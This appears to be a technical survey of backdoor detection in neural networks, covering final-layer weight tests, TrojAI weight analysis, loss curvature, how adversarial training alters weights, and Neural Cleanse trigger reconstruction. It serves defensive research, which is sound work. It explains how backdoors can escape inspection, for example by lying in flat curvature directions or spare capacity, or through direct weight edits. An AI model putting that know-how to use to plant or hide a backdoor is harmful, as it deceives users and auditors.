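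The average-weight test caught every backdoor on two image sets in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, but it failed on vision transformers. The final layer of a standard vision transformer can receive negative activations, so the sign argument does not hold there, which makes the failure less surprising.

Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, therefore looks at many properties of the final layer together:

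1. For each class, it computes up to 62 measures of the weights and bias, such as their average, spread, overall size and similarity to the other rows.
2. It averages a chosen subset of these measures to get one score per class.
3. It compares this list of scores with the average list from clean networks, using cosine similarity, and flags the network if the two are not similar enough.
4. If it flags the network, it names the class with the highest score as the target.

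| Image set | Average-weight test: backdoors caught | Clean networks flagged | DFBScanner: backdoors caught | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 15% | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 8% | 88% | 2% |
| German traffic signs | 76% | 9% | 99% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 43% | 5% | 98% | 2% |
| All | 64% | 11% | 97% | 1% |

DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per network. On the full collection of 4,320 networks with a single target class and 382 clean ones, it still caught 97% of the backdoors, but its false-positive rate rose to 4%.

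DFBScanner needs no images, but it does need reference models. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the measures and set the thresholds for each design. They list a single training recipe for each image set, so the low false-positive rates apply to clean networks trained in much the same way as the reference models and may not hold for those with a different training history.

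### The TrojAI programme

Most of the evidence on weights beyond the final layer comes from TrojAI, the US programme that Reese and colleagues describe in their final report. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and began it in 2020. A second phase from 2022 added backdoor removal to the work on detection.

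The programme ran in rounds. For each round, the evaluators prepared clean and backdoored models for some task and gave the competing teams a labelled sample. The teams used the sample to build detectors and submitted them to a server, which ran them on unseen models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered object detection, language tasks, malware detection and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to act in a simulated environment.

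Teams in the programme mostly detected backdoors by analysing weights or reconstructing triggers. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small models with plenty of labelled examples. Trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful overall, especially as the models grew larger.

### Statistics of whole layers

One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute in California, summarised each layer with a list of numbers and trained an ordinary classifier to tell clean lists from backdoored ones. The list included simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights. It also included measures of a layer's structure:

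- **Norms** measure the overall size of the weights. The Frobenius norm, for instance, is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- **Singular values** measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along successive directions.
- **Stable rank** is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It estimates how many directions matter.

If a layer has four singular values of 2, its stable rank is 16/4 = 4. If training raises one of them to 4, the stable rank falls to 28/16 = 1.75. A trigger that acts through one strong direction could cause this drop, but so could any other training that strengthens a single direction.

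The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which an inspector has to flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening the array can give different singular values, but they don't change the average or spread of the weights. The team also computed statistics for individual channels within a layer, because a change confined to one channel can disappear in the statistics for the whole layer.

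The method worked very well in some rounds, with an AUC of 0.99 on the first set of malware detectors. Its AUC was only 0.75 on a set of object detectors and 0.72 on the third set of malware detectors. On that third set, its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, so it evidently assigned high probability to some wrong answers.

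It isn't obvious why these statistics work. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored TrojAI image classifiers have larger weight norms, as one might expect of networks that have to react strongly to a small trigger. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped almost completely, and using them to tell the models apart was no better than guessing. But a classifier given the norm of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms did contain some information about the backdoor.

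### Curvature of the loss

Detectors can also use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in particular directions. A large eigenvalue means that a small change to the weights in the corresponding direction can quickly make the network worse.

In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) tracked the largest eigenvalue as networks trained on CIFAR-10, with and without poisoned data. Under all four attacks they tracked, the backdoored networks ended up with sharper curvature than the clean one, and the gap was clearest towards the end of training. They attribute this to the backdoored network having to fit two different sets of data. Their supporting theorem is weaker evidence than these measurements, because it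 gives backdoored networks a higher upper limit on curvature but doesn't show that their curvature must be higher.

However, Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found that poisoning barely changed the largest eigenvalue in a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. They attribute the large eigenvalues in such a model to the distances between the classes' average images, which hardly move when a small trigger is added to a few images. The curvature with respect to the pixels rose much more than the curvature with respect to the weights. They also cite work by Hong and colleagues, who avoided the sharp curvature by editing the weights directly to implant backdoors, with eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

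*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) trained a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, on clean digits and then trained a backdoor into it. The weight change that created the backdoor lay mostly in flat directions of the Hessian for trusted clean images. Moving the weights in those directions hardly affects the loss on clean images, which helps explain how a network can gain a backdoor and keep its accuracy. A buyer who can compute the Hessian only on clean images might therefore see little trace of the backdoor.

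### Linear weight analysis

Huster and colleagues dropped the summary statistics and asked whether a linear classifier could separate clean from backdoored models using the weights themselves. Each model becomes a single point in a space with one axis per weight, and the classifier looks for a flat boundary with the clean models on one side. The method needs a labelled set of models with the same architecture, and in its basic form it works as follows:

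1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, usually the pre-trained model from which somebody fine-tuned all the others.
2. Divide each tensor (the array of weights for one part of a layer) by its standard deviation, so that tensors on different scales become comparable.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors that best separate models held out of training.
4. Within those, score every individual weight by how far its own AUC is from 0.5, and keep the best 1,000.
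5. Train a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on those 1,000 values.

Subtracting the reference model moves all the points by the same amount, so it can't make them easier to separate by itself. It helps when combined with the scaling in step 2. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. If a weight starts at 0.500 and ends at 0.503, most of its final value was there before fine-tuning. After subtraction, only the 0.003 remains, so the scaling compares patterns of change instead of inherited patterns. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90 on a set of question-answering models.

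The table gives AUCs for both kinds of weight analysis in the later TrojAI rounds, next to those of the best competing detector that Huster and colleagues list.

| Round | Task | Layer statistics | Linear weight analysis | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
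| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

In round 13, the hidden test models had different triggers from the labelled ones and came from a different distribution. Linear weight analysis did little better than guessing. The only detector that scored above 0.8 used a form of trigger reconstruction.

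Linear weight analysis also needs many labelled models, generally about 50 for each architecture. In a round with nine combinations of task and architecture, the teams had only about 23 models for each combination. Huster and colleagues' classifiers did poorly on many of these combinations, but reached an average AUC of 0.77 when the training data also included models from that round's released test set.

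### The order of the neurons

A layer's neurons, the units that produce its activations, have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can therefore learn much the same thing but store it in different places.

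The order of neurons within a layer can differ between models, which is a serious problem for a detector that reads individual weights. The seventeenth weight in a layer might belong to an edge-detecting neuron in one model and a colour-detecting neuron in the next, so comparing the two weights is uninformative. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network mostly avoid the problem because their neurons start in the same order and tend to keep their roles.

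Huster and colleagues remove the effect of neuron order by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. Sorting discards the position of each weight but keeps all the values. On networks trained from random starting weights, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs.

For fine-tuned models, sorting can discard useful information. In a breakdown of round 11 by architecture, sorting lowered the AUC for one convolutional design from 1.0 to 0.80, although the leaderboard score for the whole round was 0.99 with or without it.

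Averages, norms and singular values don't depend on the order of the neurons, so detectors that use them don't need this step. A team from SRI designed a neural network that reads raw weights but gives the same answer for any order of the neurons. On the first malware round, it reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the team's classifier based on histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But it often needed too much memory to be practical. Ten layers with a million weights each were already too much for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

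### Spare capacity

Weight analysis tends to work less well on larger networks. Reese and colleagues explain that many small weight changes can add up to a strong response to a trigger in a large network, while a small network needs larger changes to fewer weights.

The more activations a trigger changes, the less a backdoor has to change each weight. Suppose a trigger raises each of n activations by 0.1, and the target class needs 5 more points of score to win. If the weights from those activations to the target class all rise equally, each has to rise by 5 / (0.1n). That is 0.5 when n is 100 but only 0.005 when n is 10,000, which could easily be hidden by the normal differences between weights. An average over all 10,000 weights might still reveal the shift, unless the attacker offsets it by lowering other weights.

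How much a backdoor disturbs a network's weights depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the size of the network. A network that uses most of its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one is more likely to disturb the weights noticeably than it would be in a large network with an easy task. Huster and colleagues' results on the hardest task of the nine-way round fit this explanation, since their detector did better on two simpler language models than on the more complex RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to find by choosing networks no larger than the task requires.

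With the data set and type of trigger held fixed, detection accuracy in TrojAI fell as model size increased. Reese and colleagues caution against overinterpreting this trend because other things change with size. A detector has more features to choose from in a larger model, so it needs more labelled models to avoid fitting chance differences. Without them, detection can get worse even if the backdoor is no better hidden. The larger models may also have a different architecture, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures, such as ResNets, than in others, such as VGG networks. The trend is consistent with backdoors being hidden in spare capacity, but it doesn't show how much of the decline is due to that.

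### Explained and learned signatures

The gradient argument explains what causes the final-layer signature. It identifies which class's weights should rise and under what conditions. If activations can be negative, or if the bias can raise that class's output instead of the weights, an inspector has a reason to distrust a low score.

A classifier trained on 1,000 selected weights provides no such guidance. It uses a difference between the clean and backdoored models in one collection, which may come from the backdoors or from something else about how the evaluators produced the models. A high AUC on more models from the same source can't show which explanation is right. When the TrojAI evaluators tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, many did much worse than on their own. For example, a detector from the ARM–UCSD team did well on round 3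 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4.

Some learned differences carry over from one kind of backdoor to another. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. A detector trained on networks with only one of the triggers also worked on networks with the other, with AUCs between 0.83 and 1.0 after sorting, so it must have used something the two kinds of backdoor have in common. But all the networks came from the same researchers and the same image set, which makes this an easier test than round 13.

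Even a signature with a good explanation doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues note that compressing a network, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can imitate or hide the patterns that detectors look for. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a study of language models, a detector also wrongly flagged two clean models that were unusual only in being trained at a quarter of the normal learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

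## How adversarial training changes weights and activations, and how to recognise it

Adversarial training, like a low learning rate, can make a network without a backdoor look unusual. It changes what the network learns from its data, so it can alter many of the quantities that backdoor detectors measure. In the linear example, it removed the weight on the ten weak inputs because an attacker could reverse each of them within the budget. Much the same seems to happen in deep networks, but describing it requires a broader definition of a feature.

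### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, count any function f that turns an input into a number as a feature, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

> **Useful feature:** the average of y · f(x) is above 0
>
> **Robustly useful feature:** the average of [the smallest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] is above 0

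A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful. In the linear example, each weak input is a non-robust feature, while the strong input is robustly useful. By the same definition, a trigger larger than the perturbation budget can be a robust feature of a poisoned training set.

Ordinary training uses any feature that helps. Adversarial training charges for each feature according to how far an attacker can move it. For a linear classifier with equal, independent noise in every feature, the best robust weights follow a simple rule:

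> robust weight is proportional to max(|average| − ε, 0), with the sign of the average

Here "average" means a feature's average value on class +1, and its average on class −1 is the negative of that. Adversarial training removes features whose average is smaller than the budget and reduces the weight on those with larger averages.

Adversarial training can make a classifier ignore weak features or just rely on them less, and Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) analysed both outcomes in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. In their model, an attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training data to spoil the resulting classifier. The data have one strong feature with an average of 1 and many weak features with an average of η, which the attacker shifts to either −η or 3η. Adversarial training with a budget of 2η ignores the weak features if their average is −η. If it is 3η, adversarial training still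 uses them, but gives them less weight than ordinary training does. With η = 0.01, ordinary training in the 3η case gives each weak feature 3% of the strong feature's weight. Adversarial training gives it 0.01/0.98, or about 1%, which is close to the right value for the unaltered data.

Real images don't come with a list of features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets. For one set, they recorded the late-layer activations of a robust network on each training image. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. The new set should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was accurate on normal test images and fairly resistant to attack. When they repeated the procedure with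 a standard network's activations, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

They also built training sets in which only non-robust features should help. They altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then used that class as the label. The labels look wrong to a person. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images after training on these sets.

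| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, traces of robust features might account for some of the accuracy, but they can't explain the result in the last row. There, every altered cat image might be labelled "dog", so a network that relied on the visible animal would get ordinary test images wrong. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, is good evidence that standard networks can learn from non-robust features that also work on ordinary images.

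Later work has questioned how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether these features are as useful as they seem, since truly useful features should be enough to learn good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a separate class, "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights and don't directly use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes.

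The two kinds of feature may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of real objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, adversarial training discards some real evidence about the object along with the meaningless patterns.

### Smaller gradients that look more like the object

If a network relies less on features that small changes can reverse, its loss should respond less to such changes. For a small ℓ∞ budget, the worst loss that an attacker can cause is approximately

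> worst loss ≈ L(x) + ε × (sum of the absolute gradients over all pixel values)

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the size of the input gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker is usually allowed to change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If the average absolute gradient is 0.02, an attacker can raise the loss by about 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.02 = 1.9. To limit the increase to 0.1, training has to reduce the average gradient to about 0.001.

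Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar effect for two classes with normally distributed features. They consider an attacker with an ℓ2 budget, which limits the ordinary straight-line distance that the input can move. The robust classifier learns the correct class averages but behaves as if the features were noisier than they are. For a small budget, it replaces each feature's true variance s with

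> s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

where c grows with the budget. Suppose two features both have an average of 1 and their variances are 1 and 0.01. The standard classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. With c = 0.1, the robust classifier acts as if the variances were about 1.19 and 0.137, so the weights become 0.84 and 7.3. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is simply its list of weights. Its length falls from about 100 to 7.3, mostly because the classifier is less sensitive to the second feature.

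The angle between the gradient and the line connecting the two class averages also falls, from 44 degrees to 38. This helps explain why a robust network's gradients might look more like the objects in its images, since following them moves an image from one class towards another.

Tsipras and colleagues saw such a difference when they plotted the gradient at each pixel. In standard networks the plots looked like noise, while in robust networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The plots don't show whether the gradients were smaller in robust networks, because the researchers rescaled them for display.

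They also ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training. The altered images still looked like noisy versions of the originals for a standard network, but often looked like images of another class for a robust one.

Like adversarial training, penalising large input gradients directly can make a network's gradients more meaningful to people. Ross and Doshi-Velez found this with digit and character classifiers, in earlier work that Tsipras and colleagues cite.

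### A flatter and more nearly linear loss

A network with a small gradient at the original image may still not be robust, because the loss may rise steeply a short distance away. Suppose two networks have losses of 0.1 + 2δ² and 0.1 + 2,000δ² when an attacker changes one pixel by δ. Both gradients are zero at δ = 0. At δ = 0.031, the first loss has risen by about 0.002 and the second by about 1.9.

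PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can find the steep rise in the second network. Training against PGD therefore discourages sharp curvature as well as large gradients. An inspector can measure how far the loss departs from a straight line with

> linearity gap = largest |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL| within the budget

When the loss is nearly linear, one large step in the gradient's direction works almost as well as many small ones, so comparing one-step and multi-step attacks gives a rough measure of linearity. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) made this comparison on the language model GPT-2. The difference in loss between one-step and ten-step attacks was 0.91 after ordinary training and 0.04 after the strongest adversarial training.

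This is curvature with respect to the input. Karim and colleagues measured sharper curvature in backdoored networks, but with respect to the weights, and a network can be flat in one sense and sharp in the other. Granziol and Flynn found that pixel curvature rose after poisoning, whereas adversarial training should lower it.

### First-layer filters and weight norms

By the same reasoning, adversarial training should produce smoother filters in the first layer. A 3 × 3 filter that multiplies each pixel by 1/9 and adds up the results gives 0.5 on a uniform patch with brightness 0.5. Reversing the sign of four of the nine weights to make a checkerboard reduces the output to 0.056, because most of the terms cancel. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can change either output by up to 0.031, which is 6% of the smooth filter's output but 56% of the checkerboard's. Neighbouring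 pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so filters that average them should survive adversarial training better than filters that respond to rapid changes.

In an early study by Mądry and colleagues, a robust network trained on handwritten digits used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. With its bias and ReLU, such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. This works well for digits, where most pixels are almost black or almost white, but it would discard a lot of information in photographs.

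The robust digit networks also had much more uneven biases in the final layer. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some classes are easier to attack, so the network predicts them less readily. Yu and colleagues found that a backdoor can also work through an unusually large bias for the target class, so uneven biases do not show whether a network was backdoored or adversarially trained.

The effect of adversarial training on weight norms and singular values is harder to predict. In a network with ReLU layers, the product of the layers' largest singular values limits how large the gradient of a score can be. If those values are 4 and 3 in a two-layer network, the gradient can't be longer than 12. Reducing these values is one way to make a network less sensitive, but the actual gradient may already be far below the limit.

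The norm of a layer can also change without affecting the network's behaviour. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but the first layer's norm and singular values become ten times larger and the second layer's become ten times smaller. An inspector can't interpret these numbers without reference models that have the same design and similar training.

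### Superposition in toy models

If adversarial training makes a network drop features, it could also change how the network stores the ones that remain. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1. A later layer that looks for feature j then receives

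> aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features

The sum, called interference, is usually small if only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. For example, suppose an attacker can change each feature by 0.05 and the target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Changing the target directly adds 0.05, and changing the other features adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, for a total of 0.30.

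Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable. They trained small linear networks to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. For an attack from class j to class k, the best change to the input is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W_e compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the final-layer rows for the two classes. The changes PGD found closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

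With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. The correlation between overlaps in the classes' final-layer weights and an attack's side effects on other classes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Superposition is therefore sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and its importance may vary a lot between networks. The researchers leave the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

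Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, did study that effect. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them:

> h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature the network represents has a column in W of length roughly 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 approximates the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis varied how often the input features were active. When features were rarer, the networks used more superposition and were generally more vulnerable.

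They then trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the input's length. These networks had fewer features per dimension than standard ones trained on equally rare features. In one comparison, average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one. Superposition didn't fully explain the robustness, though, because the adversarially trained networks often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

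Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy network to investigate the cause. He counted a feature as dropped if its column in W had a length below 0.01. Adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training at all four sparsity levels he tested.

The clearest result came from data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, whose maximum sizes were 6 and 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. The norm of the weights was also lower after adversarial training. In this setting at least, there is less superposition because the network represents fewer features.

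The test makes this outcome quite likely. Elimadi's settings imply an average attack budget of about 1, several times the size of any weak feature. Dropping a weak feature also adds a squared error of at most 0.2² = 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. He also reports more interference among the dropped features, but that result is hard to interpret because the formula in the paper compares the 20 hidden units instead of the 100 features.

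### Superposition and activations in image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using a few directions at a time from a large set.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation, but the activations could also be simpler in some other way. The networks' architecture is also somewhat uncertain, because the layer widths in the paper, 256 to 2,048, are those of larger ResNets.

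In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's directions were active for clean images and 351 for images altered by PGD. A weaker one-step attack raised the average only to 128. In the toy models, by contrast, the robust network had similar activations on clean and attacked inputs. If that also holds for real classifiers, comparing activations on clean and attacked images could help identify robust ones.

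Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern. They add up the activity of each autoencoder direction over many images and convert it to a share pᵢ of the total. They then calculate

> effective features F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In convolutional networks, they treat each channel (the output of one filter across the image) as a neuron.

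The experiments covered networks of many sizes, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3. The effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number rose to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Among single-layer digit classifiers, the smallest lost features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes.

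Adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 removed up to half of the effective features in its early layers, changed its middle layers little, and left its deepest layers with up to four times as many. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. They suggest that attackers can easily exploit the simple patterns in early layers with small changes to an image, so the network has to drop some of those features, but a large enough network can add others in later layers.

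These results show that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, at least by this measure. They don't necessarily contradict the other ResNet18 results, because those networks were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training on such a difficult task to reduce the number of features. The two groups also used different measures and kinds of budget.

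The counts depend on how well the autoencoder works, so they are better for comparing networks than for finding an absolute number of features. Some networks gained features at a budget of 0.1 and lost them at 0.3, which Bereska and colleagues can't explain. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, even 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. An inspector therefore needs to know the task, the size of the network and the layer before treating a low or high count as a sign of adversarial training.

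### Testing whether a network is robust

It is easier to recognise a robust network by its behaviour. An inspector who has the network and some labelled images can run four tests:

1. **Accuracy under attack.** Run PGD with several budgets and plot the accuracy. A standard network's accuracy should fall to about zero at budgets that a robust one partly withstands.
2. **Gradient size.** Measure how strongly small pixel changes affect the network's answer, and compare the result with standard and robust reference models.
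3. **Local linearity.** Compare the actual increase in loss under attack with the increase that the gradient predicts.
4. **Gradient appearance.** Plot the gradients, then run PGD with a very large budget and see whether the altered images begin to resemble another class.

The gradient of the loss can be misleading in the second test. When a network is very confident, its loss is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if a small change would reverse the answer. A better measure uses the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and the inspector can calculate

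> estimated distance to an error = margin / (sum of the margin's absolute gradients)

This is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network. In the linear example, the distance is 2/11 = 0.18 for the standard clean classifier and 1/1 = 1 for the robust clean one, so only the robust classifier's distance is above the budget of 0.2. Backdoors reduce these distances to 0.14 and 0.33, respectively, because the weight on the trigger input adds to the gradient. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the distances.

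These tests identify robustness rather than the training method that produced it. A network can become robust through ordinary training on the modified images that Ilyas and colleagues made. Bereska and colleagues list other methods that improve robustness, including penalties on the input gradient. The tests can also miss adversarial training that used a very small budget or a different kind of change. Training records would help settle such cases.

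### Masked gradients

A network can also pass some of these tests without being robust. PGD follows the gradient, so it can fail when the gradient is zero, very noisy or misleading, which is called gradient masking. Chen and Liu note that many defences seemed successful for reasons like this until researchers designed attacks that got around them.

Multiplying all the final-layer weights and biases of a standard network by 1,000 is enough to mask its gradient. Every class score becomes 1,000 times larger, so the network gives the same answers. But a margin of 2 between the top two class scores becomes 2,000, and the computer rounds the probability of every wrong class to zero. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, although the adversarial examples for the original network still work.

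This network would appear to have tiny gradients, a flat loss and good accuracy under PGD. An inspector can check for masking in several ways:

- **Attack the scores.** Chen and Liu describe attacks that reduce the margin between class scores instead of raising the loss. These would work on the rescaled network.
- **Avoid the network's gradients.** The inspector can make adversarial examples on another network and transfer them, or estimate a direction by querying the network repeatedly. If such an attack beats PGD, the gradients are probably masked.
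- **Increase the budget.** With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any image into any other. Accuracy should eventually fall to zero, so if it stays high, the attack is not working.
- **Add more steps.** In the GPT-2 study, Elimadi accepted a model as robust only if one-step and ten-step attacks gave losses within 0.10 of each other. A larger difference can mean that the model only resists weak attacks.

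The last check would miss the rescaled network, because both attacks would fail equally. How the gradients look provides some separate evidence. Tsipras and colleagues argue that masking is a less likely explanation for their networks' apparent robustness, because following the gradients eventually produced recognisable images of other classes.

None of these studies validates a way to recognise adversarial training from the weights alone. Counting dropped features works in a toy model because each column of W belongs to a known feature, which isn't true in a real network. Training a classifier on the weights of many standard and robust networks might work, as it has for backdoors, but it would need labelled models and could fail on unfamiliar architectures or training methods. For now, an inspector who can run the network should rely mainly on well-checked adversarial attacks.

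### How the two treatments compare

The table combines these results with the evidence on backdoors from the previous two sections. "Predicted" means the direction comes from a mathematical argument or the linear example, and "no measurement" means none of the studies described so far measured it.

| Quantity | Effect of adversarial training | Effect of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | Falls | Usually changes little |
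| Accuracy under small attacks | Rises | Predicted to fall; no measurement |
| Size of input gradients | Predicted to fall; no measurement in image classifiers | Predicted to rise; no measurement |
| Appearance of input gradients | More like the object | No measurement |
| Curvature with respect to the input | Predicted to fall; one-step and ten-step attacks became more alike in GPT-2 | Rose in a linear digit classifier |
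| Curvature with respect to the weights | No measurement | Rose on CIFAR-10, but barely changed in a linear classifier |
| First-layer filters | Became brightness thresholds in a digit classifier; predicted to be smoother for photographs | No measurement |
| Weight norms | Fell in toy models; no measurement in deep classifiers | No consistent change in the average |
| Singular values of the weights | No measurement | Can help detectors, but no consistent direction |
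| Final-layer weights for one class | No measurement | Average often rises for the target class |
| Final-layer biases | Became more uneven in digit classifiers | Can rise for the target class |
| Largest singular value of one class's activations | No measurement | Rose in a poisoned class |
| Number of effective features | Falls or rises, depending on the task, network size and layer | No measurement |

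## Finding a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger or probing the decision boundary

An inspector with a finished network and some clean images can also search for the trigger. A backdoor should make one class unusually easy to reach, because a single small pattern makes the network assign almost any image to that class. The inspector can use optimisation to look for such a pattern, much as PGD is used to find adversarial examples. The main difference is that PGD finds a separate change for each image, while a trigger has to work on many images.

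### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, developed a test that later detectors often use as a baseline. It treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest patch that sends images of other classes there. Two arrays describe the patch. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces:

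> altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × pattern pixel

The network's weights stay fixed. For each class t, the method then solves

> minimise over m and Δ: (loss on the altered images, with t as the label) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term falls as more of the altered images are classified as t. The second term penalizes the size of the mask. Without it, the search could paste a picture of class t over the whole image. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the altered images are still classified as t.

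This gives one mask size per class. To decide whether any of them is suspiciously small, the inspector does the following:

1. Find the median mask size.
2. Find each mask's distance from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
3. Divide each distance by 1.4826 × MAD to get the class's outlier index. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.
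4. Flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

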